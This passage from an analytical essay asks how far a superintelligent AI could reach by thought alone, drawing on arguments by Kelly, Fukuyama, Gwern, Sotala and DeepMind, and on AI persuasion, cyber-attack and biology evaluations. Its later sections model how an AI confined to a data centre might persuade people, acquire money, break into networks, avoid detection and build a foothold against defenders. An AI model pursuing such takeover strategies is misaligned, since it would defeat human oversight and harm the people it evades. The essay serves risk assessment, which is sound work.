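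But the rules of Go are complete, so AlphaGo Zero could learn by playing millions of games without contacting the outside world. Nobody has a complete set of rules for simulating a living cell, so a program that studied cells would still have to get some of its answers from real ones. Chollet's argument is stronger for problems of this kind, for the reason Kelly gives.

### Power through tools and institutions

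In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people worked. They think "intelligence" and "superintelligence" are too vague to reason with, and they replace intelligence with two separate concepts, capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Power is the ability to change one's environment, and they think it is what matters for AI's effect on the world.

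People have gained power mainly by making tools. Someone with an excavator has the same kind of brain as people with spades, but can dig a trench that would take a hundred of them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another tool, so they compare it with people who use AI, not with people working without it. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people with AI to help them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which restates their view, they add that many of the limits on AI's power do and should lie outside the AI system. For example, a program might choose the right drug for a patient, but the pharmacist will not hand it over without a doctor's signature.

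The comparison with people who use AI favours people only while they add something to what the AI can do alone. Genewein and colleagues considered defining superintelligence as a system that does as well alone as with the help of a large group of people, but they chose a different definition, partly because this one could set a much higher standard. The best chess programs more or less do as well alone, since a grandmaster's advice now adds little to their play. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people still decide whether to run the program and what to do with its moves. Their case therefore depends on people keeping that control, even when a rival might gain an advantage by giving it up.

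*AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor jump from the claim that AI's effects may arrive gradually to the conclusion that AI is continuous with past technologies. Gradual arrival is indeed weak evidence about how large the effects will eventually be, since electricity spread over decades and still changed almost everything it reached.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama gives a clear example of an external limit in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*. An engineer at a leading AI company suggested that AGI could soon provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like, but residents do not want to pay more for water, workers at the water authority fear for their jobs, shopkeepers object when crews dig up the street, and the finance minister has other priorities.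 In some cities, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and sell it at extortionate prices.

Fukuyama overstates the case when he says a superintelligent machine might understand all this but would have no way to overcome it. Many cities have built good water systems despite similar opposition, and someone had to work out whom to compensate and which allies to win over. A better negotiator might do this sooner, but would still need other people to agree, and they might refuse. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that writers on AGI treat it as a universal solvent that will dissolve human institutions. In Fukuyama's example, the residents and gangs could still block a better plan for the pipes.

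### Better minds or better equipment

Another sceptical argument is that a "superintelligence" would be a better-equipped mind rather than a new kind of mind, because the advantages people list for it are mostly speed, memory and the ability to share knowledge between copies. In one version of the argument, intelligence consists of only eight basic ways of dealing with constraints. A machine could perfect all eight, but on this account it could then become no more intelligent.

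The number eight comes from sorting constraints and the possible responses to them into types, so the list is complete only if no type is missing. Being unable to conceive of a ninth way does not prove the list complete, since the chimpanzee in the tree could not conceive of a helicopter. The claim about equipment is more plausible, but it sets no limit on what a system could do. A dragster obeys the same physics as a cyclist, yet it covers 300 metres in four seconds, which no cyclist can do. Genewein and colleagues name six advantages of digital minds over biological ones: faster input and output, faster thinking, larger memory, the ability to move between computers, exact copying, and shared experience. Nearly all of these are equipment. To judge whether a system could take over a laboratory or cure a disease, we don't need to decide whether it is a new kind of mind.

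### DeepMind's middle position

Genewein and colleagues expect AI to go well beyond the human level, and they also take the sceptics' obstacles seriously. They list six kinds of limit that would apply even to a system that met their definition, and so could do in a year what tens of thousands of experts do in ten:

| Kind of limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of signals, the energy that computation needs, and the amount of information a finite space can hold |
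| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace, such as those on organisms, economies or the weather |
| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter anyone can build, and how much time, energy and material they take |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Prediction and control, because knowledge is incomplete and measurements are imprecise |
| Complexity theory | Problems that need an impractical amount of computation |
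| Logic | Questions that no procedure can answer, such as whether any given program will ever stop |

The table's entries on real time and physical manipulation closely resemble Kelly's argument about calendar time and colliders. Physical limits on computers and the limits that chaos and complexity place on prediction are separate matters, but they have the same standing in the table.

Genewein and colleagues concede that these limits do not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing, simulate a full human brain or restore the climate and wildlife of pre-industrial times. Such predictions also require facts about the task.

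How long the real-time limit would delay a superintelligence depends partly on what can be measured. For example, if the only way to test a drug for ageing were to see whether the people who took it lived longer, a trial that began with fifty-year-olds would last for decades, and a superintelligence would have to wait for the result. If a chemical in the blood reliably showed how fast a person was ageing, the same trial might take months. The real-time limit applies equally in both cases, and a table of limits can't show which case is true because that depends on human biology.

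The limits from complexity theory are similar. They often concern the worst case, as Genewein and colleagues point out, and approximate answers can be good enough. Finding the shortest route through a thousand towns may take an enormous amount of computation, but a delivery company can accept a route that is 2% longer, which a computer can find quickly.

A related difficulty with their definition is that some ten-year projects consist mostly of waiting, such as a study that follows patients for ten years after an operation. No amount of thought would complete that study in one year. A system could meet the definition only if it found a substitute for the study, or if such tasks fell outside the "virtually all" at which it has to excel. The definition sets a very high standard for thinking without showing that every slow task can be made fast.

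Genewein and colleagues describe two opposing trends that affect the overall pace of science. AI contributes more to research each year, but each advance may also require more effort than the last. Suppose AI raised research output by 30% a year while the effort per advance grew by 25%. After twenty years, science would be advancing a little more than twice as fast as at the start. If the two figures were swapped, it would be advancing at less than half its original speed. Such a small difference between growth rates is hard to measure in the early years, so Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking several forecasts and revising them often.

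### Where the three positions part

Advocates, sceptics, and Genewein and colleagues all accept that a superintelligence would have limits and that AI could speed up science. They disagree about how high the limits are, how many experiments a goal requires, and whether people could stop the system from reaching the goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the limits on intelligence to be far above the human brain. Genewein and colleagues expect AI to pass the human level but do not say how far it will get. Among the sceptics, Cegłowski leaves the question open, while Kelly thinks people might already be near the top. Someone could agree with the advocates about these limits and still reject their conclusion about power.

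The number of experiments matters more for the week in the data centre. Yudkowsky and Soares think a better mind could learn more from existing data, test several guesses at once and skip many of the tests that people would run. Kelly expects that a goal such as immortality would take many generations of experiments on living organisms. Genewein and colleagues accept that some experiments have to run in real time, but they give no general estimate of how many. All three positions could be right about different tasks, since a mathematical proof might need no experiments and a drug that slows ageing might need twenty rounds.

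DeepMind's table omits other people. Genewein and colleagues say that laws, regulations and the ways AI can interact with the world will matter greatly, but they leave these outside the scope of their report. Advocates disagree most with Fukuyama, and with Narayanan and Kapoor, about how much other people can limit a superintelligence. Advocates regard a reluctant official or laboratory manager as a problem that a superintelligence can solve with money, persuasion or a plan that does not need that person. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that person's power to refuse as one of the main limits on AI, and one that people can choose to strengthen.

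## How much can be worked out without new experiments

Kelly and Yudkowsky disagree about how many experiments a goal needs. The number depends on why people have not already worked out how to reach the goal. Perhaps nobody has collected the necessary data, or small errors in the existing data grow until the prediction is useless, or the calculation is too long for any computer even with perfect data. More intelligence helps in all three cases, but more in some than in others.

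### Missing information

Suppose medical records show that people who take a certain vitamin live longer. The vitamin might lengthen their lives, or people who look after themselves might be more likely to take it. If the records fit both explanations equally well, no amount of thought about them will show which one is right.

Even an ideal learner can't use data to choose between explanations that predict it equally well. Solomonoff induction, Yudkowsky's standard for an ideal reasoner, halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit in the program that expresses it. If the shortest program for "the vitamin works" is three bits shorter than the shortest for "careful people take it", the starting odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the vitamin. After a million records that both programs predict equally well, the odds are still 8 to 1 and reflect only which explanation is simpler.

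Now suppose researchers decide by coin toss who gets the vitamin. They see a result that had a 2% chance if the vitamin works and a 50% chance if it doesn't. This one trial moves the odds to about 3 to 1 against the vitamin, which a million records could not do.

A more intelligent learner would still have this problem. According to Genewein and colleagues, Solomonoff induction makes the fewest prediction mistakes of any method, on average over every environment a computer could simulate. They also describe AIXI, an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff induction to choose its actions. AIXI experiments while it is unsure how its environment works and the answer would be useful, and stops once it knows enough. So even an agent at the theoretical upper limit of intelligence does experiments. They also warn that records of what others did may not be enough to learn what one's own actions would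 cause, which is the problem with the vitamin records.

Advocates can reply that people fall far short of this ideal, as Yudkowsky argued in "That Alien Message". A better mind might notice that a factory fire once cut off a city's supply of the vitamin for two years, and compare deaths there with deaths in the next city. That comparison could be nearly as good as a trial, and the figures might have been in an archive for decades. But this works only if the fire happened and someone kept the figures. The ideal is also a poor guide to how good a real machine could be, because AIXI cannot run on any computer. Genewein and colleagues note that with brute-force approximations to it, the computing power needed for each equal gain in intelligence grows very rapidly.

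### Chaos

A forecast can fail even when the theory behind it is right. Weather is chaotic, so small differences now become large differences later. If the errors in a forecast double every day and a half, they grow about a hundredfold in ten days. To forecast ten days further ahead with the same accuracy, forecasters would then need initial measurements about a hundred times as precise, such as temperatures known to a thousandth of a degree instead of a tenth. Measurements a million times as precise would extend the forecast by only thirty days.

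Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews what research on human experts implies for AI. Sotala writes that uncertain data, an uncertain model and limited computing time limit how accurate long-term predictions can be. In weather forecasting, a superintelligence could improve the model, make better use of the computer and advise on where to put the next thousand weather balloons. But it would have to estimate any temperature that nobody had measured, and chaos would magnify the error in the estimate.

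Sotala accepts that these limits are real and thinks similar ones apply to predictions about societies, but he doubts that people are near them. His main evidence is the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked volunteers to estimate the probability of events such as whether Robert Mugabe would stop being president of Zimbabwe by a certain date. The project scored them on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5. At the end of the first year the best participants, the "superforecasters", had a score of 0.25, about what someone would get by giving every correct outcome a probability of 65%. The others had 0.37, which corresponds to 57%. By the end of the second year the superforecasters had reached 0.07, which corresponds to 81%, though different questions may explain part of the gain.

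The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days before an event than the others were 100 days before it. If the others' forecasts at 100 days had been close to the limit of accuracy, nobody could have beaten them at 300. Most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects, and some spent only a few hours a day on their predictions. Sotala infers that modest improvements in thinking can let people forecast much further ahead. He adds that people seem able to consider only about three causes and six steps when they imagine how events will unfold, whereas computer models already handle thousands of variables.

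Sotala admits that it is unclear how much further ahead an AI could predict. He cites Tetlock's finding that forecasts of political events are reasonably accurate up to about a year ahead and little better than chance at three to five years. Nobody knows how much of that decline is due to the forecasters' limitations and how much to the unpredictability of events. One of Sotala's examples is a professor who predicted fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. The professor's mistake was to believe the government's promise to be ruthless about closing unproductive factories. More variables would have helped only if one of them had indicated whether the government would keep that promise.

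Another reply is that an agent need not predict what it can control. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Someone balancing a broom on one palm can't predict where it would be in ten seconds if left alone, but keeps it upright with constant small corrections. This is a good answer to the problem of chaos, but control requires physical action, so thought alone is not enough.

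### Complexity

Some problems are hard even when the data are complete and exact. A travelling salesman has a list of towns, knows every distance between them and wants the shortest round trip. The best methods that guarantee an answer take roughly 2<sup>n</sup> steps for n towns, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Each extra town doubles the work. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, so a superintelligence using these methods on a computer a million times as fast as ours could handle only twenty more towns, for example sixty instead of forty.

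Gwern breaks the sceptical argument into steps, and he thinks each one is questionable or false. The argument is that most tasks that matter are hard in this way, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. Solving them would bring only slightly larger rewards, which would make little difference in the long run.

His most important objection, which Genewein and colleagues also raise, is that figures like 2<sup>n</sup> apply to finding an exact answer in the worst case. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 0.008% too long. They needed until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer, to prove that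 it was the shortest, and nearly all of that work went into ruling out an improvement too small to matter to a delivery company.

Gwern gives larger examples. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Another program took less than fifteen seconds to search for a plan in a problem with almost twenty million yes-or-no variables. Trying every combination would have taken 2 to the power of twenty million steps.

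He also points out that complexity theory ignores how long each step takes, and better code and specialised chips can make a program many times faster. How much this helps depends on the problem. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a million times more computing makes it possible to solve a problem a thousand times as large, a much bigger gain than a gain of twenty towns.

His last objection is that small advantages can add up. Judging by their ratings, the best chess program of 2016 would take about 94% of the points against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If it won each game with that probability, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. The explosion in the number of possible positions affects both players and doesn't help Carlsen.

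The chess example depends on a long series of decisions under fixed rules, so a small advantage has time to build up. An AI with one week and three deliveries has fewer chances to build one. Approximation is also good enough for planning a delivery route, since the parcels still arrive if the route is 1% too long, but not for finding an encryption key, which fails if one digit is wrong. Gwern replies that spies seldom need to break a cipher, because they can steal the key or tamper with the computer while it is being shipped. He is probably right, though an AI would then need some way to reach the key.

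Even so, complexity seems the weakest of the three barriers, because there is a way around it that has no equivalent for missing measurements. Most practical tasks need only a nearly optimal answer, and a clever program can often find one.

Some supposed limits on computing may also turn out not to exist, because they are unproved conjectures. One concerns 3-SAT, a problem like planning a party under conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Cara comes". The task is to decide whether any guest list satisfies every condition. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is the conjecture that every method of solving 3-SAT takes at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps in the worst case, where n is the number of guests and c is a fixed positive number. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI proof that the hypothesis is false.

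Fortnow had not checked the proofs, but he thought it safe to assume the hypothesis had been disproved. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis. On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported that the experts had not yet given a verdict.

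If the proofs hold, they show that thought can remove a barrier that had shaped decades of research, but the practical gain is tiny. In OpenAI's method, the exponent grows like n × log log n / √(log n) instead of n. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, the exponent is about 0.97n for a million guests and 0.84n for a trillion. As Computational Complexity explains, the method also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

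AI has also produced a proof that points the other way. The company Physical Superintelligence announced on 6 November 2026 that its system, which uses an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* explains that, if the proof holds, quantum computers could be exponentially faster than ordinary ones only on problems with some special structure, at least when speed is measured by how often the machine has to look at its input. A program has checked the proof's logic, but the work has not yet been peer reviewed. Gwern lists quantum computers among the possible ways around complexity, and this result would narrow that option without ruling it out.

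### Mathematics without a laboratory

The case for pure thought is strongest in mathematics, where proofs need no experiments. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without such a proof could contain errors, so the number of manuscripts should not be taken as the number of theorems proved.

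A much more famous result followed in November. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and had resisted mathematicians for more than 150 years. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the announcement in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge's timeline runs from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis on 16 November, so the last stretch took less than six weeks.

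Checking the Riemann proof was also unusually quick. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* reports that dozens of people ran the Lean files, an isolated rebuild at MIT gave a byte-for-byte identical result, and one independent checker took 28 minutes. It also describes how long an earlier proof took to check. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and would say only that they were 99% certain. Hales then spent 2003 to 2014 producing a version that a computer could check.

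Such a checker can confirm only that the conclusion follows from the axioms, so people still had to make sure the files stated the right theorem. This was easy because the statement fits on one line and uses a definition already in Lean's shared library. Andrew Sutherland, who ran the checks at MIT, put the chance of a hidden problem at approximately zero.

Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right starting point and that Claude far outpaced him near the end, so the proof shows what a leading mathematician and an AI can do together. It is still a reason to doubt confident claims about what cannot be worked out by thought. Thirty-five days before the announcement, Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, had suggested that a proof might come in 2050. Mowshowitz notes that a week before the proof arrived, forecasters still expected one in about 2035.

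None of this shows that such results bring power. In an AFP interview published in The Standard, Impagliazzo said the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis would have "no immediate consequences for almost all people".

### Proteins and an enzyme

The evidence from biology is more mixed. Predicting the shape a protein's chain folds into was an open problem for half a century, until DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted most shapes well in 2020. Gwern quotes the technology writer Ramez Naam, who argued that even some important cases of protein folding are exponentially difficult. AlphaFold 2 did not need to solve the worst cases, because the proteins in living things have regularities that a program can learn.

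AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from about 170,000 known structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that researchers had been filling since 1971. Researchers found most of these structures by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them. If each structure had taken one person only a month, the archive would represent about 14,000 years of work. AlphaFold also compared each protein chain with related chains from other species, which biologists had to collect and sequence.

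In the courier scenario, the AI solves protein folding within hours. AlphaFold makes this more believable for an AI that starts today, because it can learn from the archive of known structures. But AlphaFold is poor evidence that an AI could have done the same in 1971, when there were hardly any structures to learn from. That AI would have had to calculate the shapes from physics, and nobody has found a practical way to do that for most large proteins. Kelly's complaint about "thinkism" therefore applies mainly to the years before the archive held enough structures to learn from.

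An argument in September 2026 concerned the same distinction. Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, since "helped" can describe many kinds of contribution. If Claude could have found the system from public data alone, the discovery could be made by reading existing data better, as advocates would expect. If it needed the group's findings, the case shows that an AI can make good use of new experiments, but that someone had to do them first. Settling the matter would require knowing which of the group's results Claude had seen before it made each suggestion.

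### Where a computer can mark the answer

Besides needing no data, mathematics can provide fast feedback. Lean flags a mistake at once, whether a mathematician or a program made it, and a program can then try again thousands of times a day. Sotala stresses how much human experts depend on this kind of feedback. He cites psychologist James Shanteau's comparison of professions, in which chess masters, test pilots, accountants and weather forecasters perform well, while clinical psychologists, court judges, stock brokers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Weather forecasters do the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas an intelligence analyst may face a new kind of question each time and never find out.

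Weather forecasters are on the good list even though they work on a chaotic system. Chaos limits how far ahead they can predict, but daily feedback makes them good at forecasting within that range. An AI could learn more from each piece of feedback than a person does, but in a field where it takes five years to find out whether an answer was right, it would have to wait five years too.

The barriers and the feedback together give a rough way to sort tasks for a mind that has a data centre and a week:

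| Task | What it takes besides thought | Could a week be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Nothing, since a computer can check the proof | Yes, for some theorems |
| Finding a nearly shortest route | A map | Yes |
| Predicting the shape of a protein with many known relatives | Measurements that already exist | Yes |
| Forecasting an election nine months away | Polls and news, which leave real uncertainty | Yes, but only as a probability |
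| Finding out whether a vitamin lengthens life | A long trial, or a lucky accident in the archives | Only with the lucky accident |
| Forecasting the weather on a given day two months away | Measurements far more precise than any that exist | No |

Yudkowsky reacted to the Riemann proof by predicting that the same methods would make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". This prediction fits the evidence from mathematics, as long as the tests are also quick. A computer checked the Riemann proof in 28 minutes, but a trial of the vitamin has to run until enough participants have died.

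## How far a mind with only a network connection can act on the world

A mind in a data centre could design the vitamin trial in seconds, but it would need people to run it. Someone would have to buy the vitamin, recruit participants, get an ethics committee's approval and hand out the pills. Any of these people, including the participants and the committee members, could refuse.

A mind with only a network connection could persuade people, obtain money, take over other computers, direct people or robots, and order physical goods. Each of these requires something that thought alone does not supply, such as access, trust, time, materials, or opponents too weak to stop it.

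### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

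| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

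The AI seems to have won by saying more. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did. A fast mind would have this kind of advantage even if it thought no better than a person. These results are not evidence that any single sentence could persuade everyone.

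When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline might not matter if an AI needs somebody to make one decision today, but an AI that needs lasting support would have to keep talking to people.

Persuasion also requires access and attention. The researchers paid participants for these conversations and note that 14 minutes of someone's attention is hard to get elsewhere. Login and verification systems may keep an AI from reaching the people it is trying to persuade. A laboratory manager who breaks a safety rule could also lose their job, a risk people don't face when they change their minds about a policy.

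Advocates can reply that an AI could choose whom to ask. If one person in a thousand would agree to run a strange errand, an AI that wrote to ten thousand people could expect ten helpers. But the other 9,990 would also know about the request, which is a problem if the plan has to stay secret.

### Earning and moving money

The fourth experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a fundraiser from a firm that had collected for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

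At that rate, a million conversations would raise about £213,000 more than a million chats about something else, and would require a million people with ten minutes and £1 to spare. The stakes were also low, since participants were deciding what to do with only £1, while the firm's real donors had given the charity an average of £36.50 each. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on how much participants gave.

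An AI could also sell its work. It would need customers, an account that could receive payments and, for many jobs, a person or company to sign the contract. It would also have competitors. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $16 or less in three years. They expect the kinds of thinking that today's AIs can do to become a commodity, with little difference between suppliers.

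A superintelligence could charge far more for work that no other system could do, if buyers could tell the work was good. A customer can check a computer program in an afternoon, but may need years to find out whether a new drug works. The superintelligence could steal money instead, but banks can freeze accounts and reverse payments once they notice.

### Acting on other computers

A network connection is most directly useful for breaking into other computers, because this does not require their owners' cooperation. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, builds simulated company networks and lets AI models attack them, in one case through an exercise with 32 steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Multiplying the computation a model could use by a fixed factor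 added a roughly constant amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau.

Later models completed the whole exercise. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The same version of Claude also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts.

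These networks were easy targets because they were small, nobody was defending them, and the models began with access to them. AISI also notes that the models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberate way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that designing, building and securing it took five months. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an unrelated fault did not interrupt. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168,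 so about ten such runs would fit in a week, one after another.

The result shows that current models can do original security research without human help, but the test favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not show a model could evade a capable security team. But Help Net Security also quotes him as saying it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own.

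Another evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, suggests that models' skills at attacking and hiding may improve at different rates. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on challenges about finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, up from 51%. None of its successes were against fully hardened targets.

Breaking into a computer gives an AI only what that computer contains or controls. A company's server might provide computing power, passwords and private data, but the AI would still need people or machines to do anything physical.

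### Directing people and robots

People do not always carry out good instructions well. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025.

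Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group completed the step. Combining all the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have helped a lot or not at all.

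AI seems to help people more when the work is done entirely on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The AI company Reflection asked novices to write a laboratory plan with an AI's help. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that such a trial does not test practical skill, access to materials or whether the plan would work.

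The laboratory trial is a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do with hired help. The models were much weaker than today's, they often suggested the wrong materials for one task, and the participants had to know what to ask. A better AI could watch through a camera and correct mistakes as they happened, and it could hire experienced technicians instead of novices. But Hong and colleagues gave the participants a laboratory, materials and eight weeks to work, which an AI in a data centre would have to arrange for itself. It would also have to wait just as long for cells to grow.

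Robots could do some of the physical work that a mind with only a network connection would otherwise need people to do. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI model wrote a program for a laboratory robot, which then joined pieces of DNA. Using a robot avoids the difficulty of explaining a delicate task to a beginner, but someone still has to own the robot, connect it to the network, keep it supplied and repair it when it jams.

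### Designing a factory by thought

In the courier scenario, which Kelly quotes from advocates in order to dispute it, the AI orders parts from existing suppliers for a kind of machine that nobody has built. This goes further than hiring people to do familiar work, and advocates and sceptics disagree about whether anyone could skip so many stages of development.

Part of the scenario is ordinary business, since a designer does not need to own a factory. Nvidia designs extremely complicated chips and pays another company, TSMC, to manufacture them. But TSMC can give its customers detailed rules about what its machines can make because it has long experience of making chips, and nobody has such experience with a kind of machine that does not exist yet.

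Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to manage without physical trial and error, because they consider design mostly a matter of thinking. Fukuyama argues that new products have always come from trying an idea, failing and changing the design, and that no amount of superintelligence could simulate how objects will behave in real conditions. His claim is too strong as a general rule. Engineers routinely design a bridge without building a trial bridge first, because other people have tested steel and concrete for more than a century and because they can make the bridge stronger than it needs to be. His point is more convincing for a machine made of new materials, or one with no room for a safety margin.

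If an AI designs a device with twenty new parts, and each has a 95% chance of working first time, the whole device has only a 36% chance. At 99% per part, the chance rises to 82%. The AI could improve its odds by ordering ten different designs at once. If each had a 36% chance and they failed independently, at least one would work about 99% of the time. But if all ten relied on the same mistaken belief about a material, they would all fail.

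Suppliers also limit what such a mind can do, because they make only what their equipment can make, take time to deliver, and can refuse customers they do not trust. Fukuyama adds that physical production is much harder to expand than software, which costs almost nothing to copy. The device in the scenario would avoid this problem if it could build more devices without a factory.

A bacterium can copy itself in about twenty minutes, so such machines are possible. But evolution produced bacteria through an enormous number of failures, so they are not evidence that anyone could design such a machine correctly without trials. Better evidence would be how often AI designs of an unfamiliar kind work the first time someone builds them.

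### Bad positions and small footholds

Whatever the AI uses to act, it may meet people who want to stop it. A better player can lose to a worse one from a bad enough position, and a gambling game shows how much the starting position matters. Two players have 128 chips between them and bet one chip a round until one player has them all. The better player wins 60% of the rounds. If that player starts with k chips, the chance of winning the whole game is almost exactly:

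1 − (2/3)<sup>k</sup>

With one chip, the better player wins only a third of the time, because a loss in the first round ends the game. With eight chips, only a sixteenth of the total, the chance is 96%. This supports the argument by advocates that an AI could start with a small foothold and build on it. The AI could use a little money to rent more computers, do more paid work with them, and spend the earnings on people and equipment.

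The result depends on the bets being small. If the better player starts with eight chips and has to stake everything each round, they must win four rounds in a row, and their chance of success falls from 96% to 13%. An AI would be staking everything if people cut its connection the first time they caught it. It would be making small bets if its failures went unnoticed, as they did in AISI's exercises, where tripping an alarm had no consequences for the attacker.

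The result also depends on the 60% chance of winning each round. If the opponents improve until each round is even, the chance of winning from a start of eight chips falls to 6%. Defenders can also use AI to find their own weaknesses before an attacker does. When AISI tried several leading models on its own systems, every model found problems worth fixing. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes similar work by government teams, who got the best results by giving models narrow tasks and having a human expert check anything important.

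The balance between attackers and defenders is hard to judge. Defenders can examine their own systems at leisure, but they have to fix most of the weaknesses, while an attacker may need only one. Haigh estimates in Help Net Security that openly available models trail the best ones by four to six months. If a superintelligence appeared gradually, many of its opponents would have AI almost as capable. They would be much less protected if AI improved enormously within those months.

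The models in AISI's tests started inside the network, so the results are better evidence of what an AI could do once inside than of whether it could get in. Mathur reports that the next version of Zero Energy will include one test that starts inside the network and another that starts outside.

An AI would also need time to build up resources. If it began with $1,000 and doubled its money every month, it would have more than a billion dollars after twenty months, but only about $1,180 after the first week.

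## Whether a machine the size of a brain meets the limits of a brain

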